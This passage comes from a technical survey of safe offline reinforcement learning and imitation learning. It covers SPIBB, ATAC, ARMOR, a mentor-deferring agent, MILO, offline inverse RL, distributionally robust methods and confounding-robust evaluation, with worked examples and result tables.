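Laroche and colleagues use a simpler rule, SPIBB. A state-action pair with fewer than N∧ records keeps the probability the demonstrator gave it. The learner chooses the remaining probabilities to maximise value in the estimated model, without a penalty. Suppose physicians give drug A 50% of the time, drug B 30% and drug C 20%, and only C has too few records. The new policy still gives C 20% of the time and moves the other 80% to whichever of A and B has the higher estimated value. Unlike behaviour regularisation, SPIBB does not discourage departures from the demonstrator's policy that the data support well.

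With V as the largest possible absolute value of a return, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π_b) + estimated improvement − (4V/(1 − γ)) √((2/N∧) ln(2SA·2ˢ/δ)).

The estimated improvement is the difference between the two policies' values in the estimated model. SPIBB can therefore guarantee no loss only when this improvement is at least as large as the last term. With 20 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1 and δ = 0.05, policy values lie between −10 and 10, and reducing the term to 1 takes a threshold of about 6.8 million records. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one, used a threshold of 10 for SPIBB in its comparisons. In this example, that would make the term more than 800. The theorem explains why copying helps, but it does not certify the policies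 trained in practice.

SPIBB's safety in practice therefore rests on experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and measured both average performance and the average over the worst 1% of runs. On randomly generated problems, SPIBB did better than the existing methods on both measures. The method based on reweighted episodes did best with δ set to 0.9, a confidence level of only 10%. A variant of SPIBB lets the learner lower the probability of a poorly recorded action but not raise it. This variant has no proof of safety, but it was even safer in the tests and usually performed better.

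Later work reduces the amount of data needed or adds other protections. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known links between transition probabilities, so that records of one state-action pair also help estimate those of others. A policy can match the demonstrator's average return and still enter dangerous states more often. To address this, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield that uses the data to restrict the policy to actions that are safe with high probability. The shield improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce.

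### Relative pessimism for any reference policy

The worst improvement can also come from a set of value functions. Adversarially trained actor-critic (ATAC), the neural-network version of PSPI that Ching-An Cheng and coauthors published in 2022, relies on the identity

J(π) − J(π_b) = 1/(1 − γ) × average of [Q(s, π) − Q(s, a)],

where Q is the true value function of π, Q(s, π) is its average over the actions that π takes in s, and the outer average is over the demonstrator's own states and actions. The learner can therefore estimate the difference from the records. ATAC finds a value function (the critic) that makes this average as low as possible while still fitting the data, and then changes the policy (the actor) to raise it. Copying the demonstrator scores zero under every value function, so an exact solution with suitable settings does no worse than the demonstrator. In practice, its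 ordinary backups break this guarantee.

ATAC must use the behaviour policy as its reference, which may be the wrong standard. A robot's dataset may contain activities unrelated to the task, and an engineer may already have a working controller to use as the reference instead. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) allows any reference policy that the learner can query in every state. Its method, ARMOR, uses Petrik and colleagues' objective with a likelihood set based partly on how well each model fits the recorded rewards.

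Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning (ARMOR) gives an example with five cells in a row. The demonstrator always went left and earned 0.1. The reference policy always goes right, which earns 1, but the data does not show this. A learner that maximises worst-case return goes left, because the right end might be worth nothing. ARMOR goes right because it maximises worst-case return relative to the reference. Going left could earn 0.9 less than the reference, while copying the reference cannot earn less.

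However, ARMOR's guarantee is only relative to the reference policy. If the right end were worth nothing, ARMOR would still go there and lose the 0.1 that the data clearly showed was available. Its guarantee against other policies therefore contains two coverage coefficients, one for the comparator and one for the reference. If the data cover the reference badly, ARMOR is still guaranteed to match it, but not to find the best policy in the data.

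ARMOR is also less sensitive than other methods to the size of the model set. Its policy does no worse than the reference for any set that contains the true model, so making the set too large can only reduce its improvement over the reference. As with RAMBO, the neural-network version replaces the strict limit on fit with a penalty, so the theorem does not cover it.

| Method | Reference | When it can promise no loss, with high probability |
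|---|---|---|
| Reweighted episodes | Any known level of performance | The demonstrator's action probabilities are known and the lower bound clears the reference on separate data |
| Robust baseline regret | Any given policy | The set contains the true model and the solution is exact |
| SPIBB | Demonstrator | The behaviour policy is known and the estimated improvement exceeds the error term |
| ATAC | Demonstrator | The value functions are rich enough, the settings suitable and the solution exact |
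| ARMOR | Any policy that the learner can query | The set contains the true model and the solution is exact |

### An agent that defers to a mentor

The methods so far fix a policy before deployment. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies a learner that keeps learning while it acts and can ask a mentor (a person or a trusted policy) to choose an action for it. Each world model may use the whole history, since the current state might not contain everything relevant.

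The agent starts with a prior probability for every world model in a countable class and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. At each step it adds models to a set, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. If the top four models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 8% and 4% and β = 0.9, it takes the first three, which add up to 93%. It then finds the policy with the highest minimum value over the models in the set. A larger β brings in less likely models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

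To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws a world model and a model of the mentor's behavior according to its beliefs. It then computes what the mentor would earn under these models. If this exceeds the agent's pessimistic value plus a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the pessimistic value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's value eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened. Let w_E be the prior probability of a model that agrees with the real world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, rather than the mentor, is at most

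(1 − β)/w_E.

Until E happens, the data cannot distinguish this gloomy model from the true one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. The true model's probability is also unlikely to fall far, since the chance that it ever drops to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. If β is close enough to 1, the gloomy model therefore stays in the agent's set. Any policy that immediately causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent prefers another action if one has a positive worst-case value, and otherwise defers.

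The theorem does not require anyone to describe E in advance, or even to recognise it as bad. This is its main attraction, since designers cannot list every possible disaster, but it also means that the agent avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones unless the mentor introduces them. The theorem also does not protect against harm that the mentor causes.

An agent that is cautious about new events can still act differently from its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth ½, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

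The proof assumes that the true world model and the mentor's true policy both have positive prior probability. The model class must also contain the gloomy model, which Cohen and Hutter ensure by including every world model within given limits on computing time and memory. Checking whether E has happened must fit within slightly tighter limits. Real rewards must stay above some positive number, so that zero is worse than any reward the agent will receive.

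With a broad class of models, w_E may be tiny. If w_E is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. If the mentor makes all the decisions for a long period before the agent starts, the true model's probability could rise, and w_E would rise in the same proportion.

The agent is guaranteed to match the mentor only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite-time performance bound for environments this general, which may contain traps that an agent cannot escape. The agent is also hard to compute, because it must update its beliefs over the whole class and then solve a max-min problem over entire histories. They concede that this is tractable only for very simple classes, and offer the agent as a model for practical approximations.

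## Demonstrations without recorded rewards

Every guarantee so far relies on some record of how good the outcomes were. Even Cohen and Hutter's agent, which can defer to a mentor, sees a reward at every step. But many datasets show only what an expert did. A skilled driver's log contains the steering and braking but no score, and people may not know how to write a formula that trades speed against risk. The learner is then uncertain about the goal as well as the transition model.

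If the learner knows nothing about the reward, it cannot give any policy a useful lower bound, because the true reward could penalize whatever the policy does. But by using the expert's behaviour as a comparison, the learner can limit how far its policy falls short of the expert, whatever the true reward is.

### A game over rewards

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted average of k features that a designer has chosen, such as speed and avoiding collisions. The learner does not know the weights w, except that none is negative and they add up to 1. Let μ(π) list the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π, so that J(π) = w · μ(π). The learner estimates the expert's totals, μ_E, from the recorded episodes and solves

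max over π of min over w of [w · μ(π) − w · μ_E].

This is the worst-case improvement over a baseline, with uncertain rewards in place of uncertain transitions. The worst-case reward puts all the weight on the feature where the policy compares worst with the expert. A policy that beats the expert by 2 on speed but falls short by 1 on safety therefore scores −1, while one that beats the expert by 0.2 on both features scores 0.2.

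The best possible score is never negative. For any fixed reward, some policy does at least as well as the expert, and von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first. The score is positive if some policy beats the expert on every feature. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng tries to match the expert's totals. This guarantees a policy almost as good as the expert, but if the expert performs badly, the policy will perform almost as badly.

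In each round of Syed and Schapire's algorithm, one player finds the best policy for the current weights, then the other shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares badly with the expert. The final policy is to choose one round at random and follow its policy throughout. With γ = 0.9 and features between −1 and 1, returns range from −10 to 10. Guaranteeing a return no more than 1 below the expert's, with 95% probability, takes about 8,600 expert episodes for 3 features and about 15,000 for 100.

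They tested the method on a simulated three-lane road, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Expert | Expert's driving | Matching the expert | Worst case over rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast but careless | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Same | Fast, 0.5 collisions per second |
| Deliberately bad | Slow, 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second | Same | Medium speed, no collisions or departures |
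| None | | | Medium speed, no collisions or departures |

The improvement comes from the designer's knowledge that speed is good and collisions are bad. If the designer is unsure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend adding its negative as another feature. Doing this for every feature makes the value of the game zero, so the learner can only aim to match the expert.

These results assume a known transition model. Syed and Schapire also sketch a version that estimates the model from the expert's episodes and uses the estimate only for state-action pairs that the expert visits often. Every other pair leads to a "dead state", much like the HALT state that MOReL introduced 13 years later. The number of episodes needed grows roughly as S³A/ε³.

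### MILO: adding records of worse behaviour

An expert driver seldom drifts towards the edge of the road, so the expert's data contains few examples of how to recover. Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021) report in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* that no algorithm that uses expert data alone can avoid this problem in the worst case. (Covariate shift is the distributional shift that an imitator faces.) *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) trains an imitator on expert data alone with an adversarial objective. It addresses datasets that contain the expert's states in the wrong proportions, which is a narrower problem than missing states.

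Chang and colleagues add a large dataset from a behaviour policy that may be much worse than the expert. These records show where actions lead, and the expert's records show which actions to prefer. Their method, MILO, first fits a transition model to the large dataset. Let σ(s, a) be an upper limit on the model's L1 error, and let H be the number of steps. MILO then chooses the policy π that minimises

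max over f in ℱ of [average of f + b along π's path in the model − average of f over the expert's records].

Here f is a candidate cost function with values between 0 and 1, and ℱ is a class that contains the true one. The penalty b(s, a) = Hσ(s, a), with σ capped at 2, does not depend on f. By the simulation lemma, it is large enough to cover the model's errors whichever cost function is true. Apart from sampling error in the expert's records, the score is therefore an upper bound on the policy's per-step cost minus the expert's.

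The guarantee follows from the inequality behind pessimism, with the expert as the comparator. With J as minus the total cost and n_E expert records, Chang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

J(expert) − J(π̂) ≤ 8H² × average of min(σ, 1) along the expert's path + 2H √(ln(2|ℱ|/δ)/(2n_E)).

As in MOPO's guarantee, the model-error term combines the model's errors and the penalty along the expert's path. It shrinks as the large dataset grows, provided it covers the expert's path. In the tabular case with n records, the term is of order H²√(CS²A/n), where C is the expert's concentrability coefficient. The behaviour policy can be poor as long as C is small.

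The expert-sample term arises because a small sample misestimates the average cost of the expert's decisions, and the adversary picks the cost function with the most damaging error. With 10 steps, 1,000 candidate cost functions and δ = 0.05, this term is 4.6 on a scale of 10 for 100 expert records and 0.46 for 10,000. An average model error of 0.001 along the expert's path would add 0.8.

Behaviour cloning has a bound of order H²√(ln|Π|/n_E), so it needs many more expert records as tasks get longer. In MILO's bound, the factor H² applies only to errors that ordinary records can reduce. This helps when expert records are much harder to collect than other data.

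The practical version of MILO uses an ensemble of neural networks, with their largest disagreement as the penalty, and adds a cloning term to the objective. Nobody has shown that this disagreement is a valid σ. In the hardest test, making a simulated humanoid walk, the expert scored 3,248 and the behaviour policy 1,505, about 46% of the expert's score. With a million records from the behaviour policy and only 100 state-action pairs from the expert, MILO reached 88% of the expert's score. Cloning those 100 pairs failed completely. Cloning both datasets together did better but still fell well short, because cloning imitates good and bad decisions alike.

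The table shows the results on all five robots, averaged over five runs. The last two columns come from datasets that Chang and colleagues collected with a behaviour policy about half as good and with random actions.

| Robot | Behaviour policy, % of expert | MILO, % of expert | With a weaker behaviour policy | With random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 25 | 95 | 66 | 42 |
| Walker | 45 | 72 | 27 | 23 |
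| Cheetah | 66 | 96 | 1 | 1 |
| Ant | 40 | 102 | 99 | 21 |
| Humanoid | 46 | 88 | 72 | 8 |

MILO beat behaviour cloning and ValueDICE, another imitation method, on all five tasks. Its scores fell with worse data, as the theory predicts, but by widely varying amounts. Some of this variation may arise because Chang and colleagues used the behaviour policy's score as a stand-in for coverage. In the ablation they highlight, removing the penalty lowered final scores and made training less stable on the hopper and the walker.

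Cloning can learn these tasks from one complete expert episode, so Chang and colleagues deliberately made the tests harder for it by drawing only a few isolated pairs from 100 episodes. MILO had a large advantage over cloning in these tests, where expert data were extremely scarce. When given as many expert pairs as one episode contains, MILO also reached expert level on the walker and the humanoid.

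### Estimating the expert's reward

MILO uses cost functions only to train its policy. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to recover the reward itself, which researchers could then use to explain the expert's aims or to train policies for other tasks. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives the example of a health economist who wants to know how physicians weigh risks against benefits.

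The usual model assumes that the expert chooses better actions more often but not always:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, ·)).

If one drug's value is 1 higher than another's, the expert chooses it 73% of the time. Kang shows that econometricians and machine-learning researchers separately arrived at the same formula for this probability. Econometricians attribute the variation in the expert's choices to unrecorded influences, while machine-learning researchers attribute it to a bonus for randomness.

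The method of Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, looks for the reward that makes the expert's recorded choices most probable. It starts by fitting a transition model to a large dataset, with a penalty u(s, a) where the model is uncertain. It then repeats two steps:

1. It improves the policy in the learned model, using the current reward minus the penalty.
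2. It raises the reward on the expert's path and lowers it on the policy's simulated path.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the second step raises a feature's weight when the expert collects more of it than the policy does. This resembles the adversary's move in Syed and Schapire's game.

The policy is pessimistic in that it avoids regions where the model is unreliable, but the learned reward can cancel this effect. The policy depends only on r − u, the reward minus the penalty, so if r can be any function, the learner can raise r by u and get the same best-fitting policy as without a penalty. The penalty therefore affects the best fit only if the class of rewards is too limited to cancel it. In practice, it may also influence training that stops before reaching the best fit.

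Zeng and colleagues prove that the model needs to be accurate only where the expert goes. With linear rewards and enough data, their method finds a policy whose choices are close to the expert's on average. The guarantee covers only how well the reward predicts the expert's choices in the recorded environment, so the reward may not be the true one.

In tests on three simulated robots, with 5,000 expert demonstrations and three transition datasets for each, the method scored highest on six of the nine robot-dataset combinations, all with the cheetah or the walker. On the cheetah it reached 63% to 92% of the expert's score, and did best when the transition data included expert behaviour. In another test, policies trained by running MOPO on a different dataset, labelled with a learned reward, performed about as well as policies trained by running the whole method on that dataset.

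### Pessimism inside the reward

*CLARE*, by Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), builds caution into the reward instead. Its reward function minimises

Z × (average r on simulated pairs) − (average r on expert pairs) − (average βr on all recorded pairs) + a term that keeps rewards small,

where β is a weight for each recorded pair and Z = 1 + average β. This pushes rewards down on simulated pairs and up on recorded ones, as COMBO does with values. The policy then learns in the model with this reward.

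If the model's uncertainty at an expert pair exceeds a threshold u, CLARE removes that pair's weight and spreads it evenly over all the well-modelled pairs in both datasets. If 2,000 of 5,000 expert pairs are above the threshold, the policy's target is 60% expert behaviour and 40% an average of the well-modelled pairs. If the other dataset is much larger, most of that 40% is poor behaviour.

Yue and colleagues derive this rule from a bound on the learned policy's shortfall. For rewards between −1 and 1, and returns multiplied by 1 − γ, the shortfall is at most

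2γ/(1 − γ) × average model error on the policy's simulated path + 2 × distance from the expert's records + 2 × sampling error in those records,

where all three are total variation distances. Moving a share m of the path away from one of the expert's decisions adds 2m to the bound. It is worth doing only if the model error there exceeds the lowest error anywhere by more than (1 − γ)/γ. At a discount factor of 0.9 this margin is 0.11, but at 0.99 it is only 0.01, so in a long task the bound favours abandoning the expert over very small errors. The practical algorithm uses a tunable threshold and the networks' predicted standard deviations, since it cannot measure the true model error.

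In Yue and colleagues' tests, CLARE scored highest on 11 of 12 combinations of robot and data. Each dataset had 10,000 records, at least half of them from an expert. Lowering the threshold, which makes the method more cautious, improved results in the comparison they show, though the best setting varied between tasks. They also ran COMBO inside ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. This combination never scored above 114 on tasks where CLARE scored between 1,114 and 4,991. Pessimistic values did not compensate for a badly extrapolated reward, although scores this low could also be due to poor tuning.

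In Zeng and colleagues' tests, CLARE scored between 437 and 841 on the cheetah task, much worse than the 4,900 or so it scored in the CLARE paper's tests, where half the data was expert and half was mediocre. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the much larger share of non-expert data in their tests, since CLARE also trains its policy to match that data. The example with 5,000 expert pairs shows how this can happen.

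### Newer methods and a harder test

Some recent methods avoid a transition model. *SR-Reward* (2025) lowers the learned reward for unrecorded behaviour close to the demonstrations. Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, alternates between conservative Q-learning and updating the reward to agree with the resulting values. Park's penalty for a recorded action a is

ln Σ exp(Q(s, ·)) − Q(s, a),

which is minus the logarithm of that action's probability under the usual model of an expert. Lowering the penalty therefore makes the recorded actions more probable, so in this method conservatism and imitation amount to the same thing.

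With one expert episode, BiCQL-ML did better than cloning and two other methods on three of four robots. Park did not compare it with CLARE or Zeng and colleagues' method. Park tested the learned rewards by training new policies on them in the simulator, so the scores don't show how well the method would work without further trials.

In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) tested methods on demonstrations from experts that avoid rare losses. In one task, a cheetah had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step on which it ran too fast, and the expert learned to be careful. Each method received 10 expert episodes. Zeng and colleagues' method also had a transition model trained on data from policies that ignored such risks.

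| Robot | Expert | Wu and colleagues | Behaviour cloning | ValueDICE | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 3,540 | 3,469 | 2,828 | 1,259 | 826 |
| Hopper | 892 | 886 | 346 | 260 | 192 |
| Walker | 1,478 | 1,526 | 1,321 | 798 | 240 |

The pessimistic method came last on all three, well behind plain cloning. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the model's data and the expert's behaviour. Their explanation fits the theory, which requires the transition data to cover the expert's path. But ValueDICE, which uses no transition model, also did worse than cloning. Both methods assume that the expert cares only about average returns, and that assumption probably explains part of the shortfall.

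On standard data without these risks, Zeng and colleagues' method scored 11,231 on the cheetah task, while Wu and colleagues' method scored 7,779, or 11,239 with the same amount of data. An additional dataset can therefore help or hurt considerably, depending on whether it covers what the expert does.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Even unlimited expert data would not identify the reward. In the usual model, the expert's choices reveal only differences between the values of actions in the same state. Take any function V(s) and set

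r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

For any V, an expert with this reward would behave exactly as the recorded expert does. For example, if physicians give a drug 73% of the time, the records are consistent with the drug having an immediate benefit worth 1, or having no immediate benefit but leading to a next state worth 1.11 more at γ = 0.9.

This does not affect a learner that only imitates the expert in the same environment, because all these rewards lead to the same policy there. But it matters if the learner uses the reward where actions have different consequences. For example, a reward that assigns the drug an immediate benefit would still favour it in a hospital where the drug no longer helped patients later.

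Kang describes a way to settle the question that goes back to a 2002 result by Magnac and Thesmar. The analyst fixes the reward of one action in every state, for example by assuming that waiting always earns 0. This determines V and hence all the other rewards, but their accuracy depends on the assumption, which the analyst cannot test using the expert's choices.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead keep every reward that fits the evidence and maximise performance under the worst of them. They apply Syed and Schapire's idea to a set of rewards that the evidence has already narrowed. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, applies it to the smaller problem of assessing a preference between two policies.

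The set of possible rewards also depends on how good the expert is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines several demonstrators and allows each to fall short of the best possible return by a stated amount. A larger allowance keeps more rewards in the set. If the allowance is smaller than a demonstrator's real shortfall, the set excludes the true reward, and the worst case over the remaining rewards is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the policy's true value. When the shortfalls are unknown, the user has to choose the allowances.

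## Misleading demonstration data and changed dynamics

Most of the bounds so far assume that the records are an accurate sample from the environment where the policy will act. But a hospital may have changed its equipment since it made the records, its physicians may have acted on things they never wrote down, and some entries may be false. Collecting more records of the same kind does not fix these problems. The learner has to widen the set of models it treats as possible, and someone must use knowledge from outside the data to judge by how much.

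### When the environment has changed

If a hospital has replaced its infusion pumps, the learner has to allow for both the change and the limits of the old records. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, deal with these by taking two minimums:

min over P in 𝒫 of [min over P′ in Φ(P) of J(π, P′)].

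Here 𝒫 is the set of models that fit the old records, and Φ(P) is the set of all models the environment might have changed into if P was the old model. If 𝒫 contains the true old model and Φ allows for the actual change, the result is a lower bound on the policy's value in the new environment.

The radii of the two layers add up when both use L1 distances, but not when the change in dynamics is measured by KL divergence, as in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022). For each state-action pair, the new probabilities p can be any that satisfy Σ p ln(p/p₀) ≤ ρ, where p₀ are the old probabilities. In the three-state backup, ρ = 0.1 lets the adversary change probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to about 0.22, 0.37 and 0.41, which lowers the average from 7.5 to 5.9.

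For the limited data, Shi and Chi subtract a penalty from each backup, roughly

1/(ρ(1 − γ)) × √(1/(p_min N)),

where N is the number of records for the pair and p_min is the estimated probability of its rarest recorded outcome. Rare outcomes matter because the adversary magnifies them. With ρ = 0.1, it can raise a complication's probability from 1% to 8%. If the records happen to show 2% instead of 1%, it can raise it to 11%, so an error of one percentage point becomes an error of three. And if the complication is missing from the records, as happens in 37% of samples of 100, the adversary cannot add it at all, because the KL divergence would be infinite. The guarantee therefore starts only once the dataset is large enough for every possible outcome of every recorded pair to have appeared. A KL set also never protects against an outcome that was impossible in the old environment.

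An L1 set allows new outcomes, but it requires data with wider coverage. Both guarantees need data that cover the best robust policy in every environment the set allows. An L1 adversary can send that policy to any state, so the data must include the policy's choice in every state, whereas a KL adversary can only send it to states it could already have reached.

Shi and Chi prove that their method needs on the order of SC/(p_min(1 − γ)⁴ρ²ε²) records for a shortfall of ε in worst-case value, where C now covers all the allowed environments and p_min refers to the best robust policy's decisions. With 100 states, C = 2, p_min = 1%, γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, a shortfall of 1 on a scale of 10 takes about 20 billion records before constants and logarithms, compared with 200,000 at the best rate for an unchanged environment. Some of this difference comes from the proof, because the formula goes to infinity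 as ρ approaches zero even though the problem turns back into the ordinary one. Their lower bound for small ρ has no 1/ρ² factor. For very wide sets, their upper and lower bounds differ only by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². The KL guarantee of Blanchet and colleagues has no p_min, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps. They leave open whether any method for large state spaces can avoid both p_min and exponential growth.

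Shi and Chi tested their method on a gambler who bets on coin flips until the balance reaches 50 or 0, or 100 bets have passed. The coin in the data came up heads 60% of the time. With 100 samples for every decision at every step, subtracting the penalty brought the policy closer to the best robust one from every starting balance. They then changed the probability of heads. A policy that was optimal for the old coin won most often when the new one was similar, but did much worse than the robust policies once the probability of heads fell below about 50%. Setting ρ to 0.01 protects against a coin with about 53% heads and setting it to 0.2 protects against one with 29%, but the old flips don't indicate which value to choose.

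### Imitating an expert in changed surroundings

An imitator has no rewards from which to compute a worst-case value. Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, take the worst case over imitation error instead. Their method, BE-DROIL, solves

min over π of max over P of [average error of π in copying the expert, over the states that the expert would visit under P].

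This assumes that the expert's rule would still work after the change. MILO had extra records showing where other actions lead, but BE-DROIL has only expert records from one environment, so the adversary can only reweight them. For example, if stronger gravity would make a walking robot stumble more, the records of recovering from a stumble should get more weight. States that never appear in the records get no weight.

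The adversary needs a limit on how far it can shift the expert's occupancy. If the transition probabilities for each state-action pair change by at most ρ in total variation (half the L1 distance), the occupancy changes by at most ρ/(1 − γ) in the same measure. With γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.01 already gives a limit of 1, the largest possible, so this limit alone would let the adversary put all the weight on the worst record. An earlier method, distributionally robust behaviour cloning (DRBC), relies on such a limit. BE-DROIL adds the balance equation, which requires the flow into each state to match the flow out of it. If a skid can only follow an icy bend, the adversary cannot make skids common without making icy bends at least as common.

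Solving for the worst case gives each recorded transition a weight that rises with

error in s + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where Q acts as a value function for imitation error. A transition therefore counts for more if it leads somewhere the imitator copies badly. The learner alternates between updating Q and training the policy on the weighted records.

Agrawal and colleagues trained on four simulated robots and then changed three physical properties of each, such as gravity, joint stiffness or motor range. BE-DROIL held up better than DRBC and plain cloning in ten of the twelve combinations. DRBC did better on the cheetah under extra damping and friction. They attribute this to having tuned BE-DROIL only on the ant robot, while DRBC had separate settings for each robot.

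*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) gives a much faster version of the same idea. It starts from a behaviour foundation model, a network that has learned a whole family of policies from exploratory data without rewards. A short vector z selects one policy, so learning a new task only requires finding a good z from a few demonstrations. The robust version leaves the network unchanged and picks the z with the lowest worst-case imitation error. In the light variant, the adversary can shift weight freely between recorded states. If the error is 0.1 in 90% of states and 1 in the rest, moving 20% of the weight to the high-error states raises the average from 0.19 to 0.37. The heavy variant adds the balance equation as a constraint.

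Agrawal and colleagues ran 60 combinations of task, physical change and pretraining data, with four demonstrations per task. The heavy variant usually did best as the changes grew, followed by the light variant and then ordinary task inference. Not counting pretraining, finding a policy took 10 minutes with the heavy variant and 5 with the light one, against more than 5 hours for DRBC and 6 for BE-DROIL. The comparison with DRBC and BE-DROIL is not entirely even, because a pretrained behaviour foundation model also produced the demonstrations. Choosing the size of the uncertainty set is another weak point. On a jumping task, small sets did better in the unchanged environment but performed much worse when the ground's stiffness changed. They chose a limit of 0.8 based on this test, which a learner with only the old records could not have run.

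### Stopping instead of acting

All of these methods have to act in every state, however unfamiliar. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) lets the imitator stop instead. It places no limit on how the environment changes, but the learner also needs recordings of the states the expert visits in the new environment, though not the actions it takes. For example, dashcam footage from a new city shows where good drivers went but not how they steered.

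Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, keeps every candidate policy that agrees with all the old demonstrations. It follows one of these, uses a few others as validators, and stops at the first state where any validator would act differently. If the expert's policy is among the candidates, the danger is that the algorithm departs from it before any validator disagrees with the algorithm's action.

A few validators are enough to make it rare for the expert to object before all of them. If K validators and the expert were drawn from the same distribution, each would be equally likely to object first on any trajectory, so the expert would object strictly before all the validators with probability at most 1/(K + 1). Which candidate is the expert is unknown, but a minimax argument shows that some distribution over validators works about as well against every candidate. The algorithm uses the new recordings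 to choose that distribution.

The resulting guarantee limits both how often the policy stops in the old environment and how much worse it does than the expert in the new one before stopping. It does not weaken as tasks get longer, provided the total cost of an episode stays limited. For 1,000 deterministic candidate policies and 95% confidence, guaranteeing that both figures stay below 10% (the second as a share of the highest possible cost) takes about a million episodes of each kind. With 10,000 of each, the bound exceeds 100%.

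Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version with 30 demonstrations, and the expert took over when it stopped. The last column shows how much of the gap between the plain imitator's return and the expert's return this combination recovered in the new environment.

| Task | Change | Episodes stopped in old environment | Difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 2.4% | 99.8% |
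| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 6.2% | 98% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 3.5% | 61% |
| Two-legged walker | 40% of normal motor torque | 1.6% | 51% |

These scores include the expert's work after each handover, so a policy that handed over at once would recover everything. The method's achievement is recovering performance while rarely stopping in the old environment. Choosing the validators carefully mattered only for the pendulum, and a random committee did about as well elsewhere. The method recovered only 11% to 14% under milder changes to the walker, and nothing after a single shove at the start, because the later states looked familiar. The guarantee also does not limit stopping in the new environment, where a large change could make the policy stop in nearly every episode.

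### When the demonstrator knew more than the records show

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are strong and half are frail, but the records omit this. A drug lowers the chance of survival from 90% to 85% for strong patients and from 50% to 45% for frail ones. Physicians can see who is frail, and they give the drug to 90% of strong patients and 10% of frail ones.

Treating everyone would give 65% survival, and treating no one would give 70%. In the records, however, 81% of treated patients and 54% of untreated patients survive. The drug seems to save many lives because nine in ten of the treated patients were strong to begin with. With 10,000 treated patients, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound of about 80% for treating everyone. The calculation is correct for patients like those treated, but the new policy would treat a different mix of patients.

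No analysis of these records can recover the true figures. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) bounds how wrong the estimates could be if the hidden information had only a limited influence on treatment. The limit is a number Γ ≥ 1, the most by which knowing the hidden information may multiply or divide the odds of each action. Here the average odds of treatment are 1 to 1, but they are 9 to 1 for a strong patient and 1 to 9 for a frail one, so the true Γ is 9.

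This limit bounds each record's weight. To estimate survival if everyone were treated, an analyst would weight each treated patient by the inverse of that patient's probability of receiving the drug. With Γ = 9, that probability lies between 10% and 90%, so the weight lies between 1.11 and 10. The average weight must be 2 because half the patients were treated. To get the lowest estimate, the analyst gives survivors weights of 1.11 and divides the remaining weight among the patients who died. Reversing this gives the highest estimate.

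| Γ | Survival if everyone is treated | Survival if no one is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden influence) | 81% | 54% |
| 2 | 71.5% to 85.8% | 40.5% to 65.5% |
| 3 | 62.0% to 87.3% | 36.0% to 69.3% |
| 9 | 45.0% to 89.4% | 30.0% to 74.4% |
| *Truth* | 65% | 70% |

The intervals begin to overlap at a Γ of about 2.4. An analyst who is sure that physicians' private knowledge changes the odds of treatment by a smaller factor could conclude that the drug helps, but here both the assumption and the conclusion are wrong. The analyst cannot estimate Γ from the data, and more records do not narrow the intervals. If physicians never treated frail patients, no finite Γ would be large enough.

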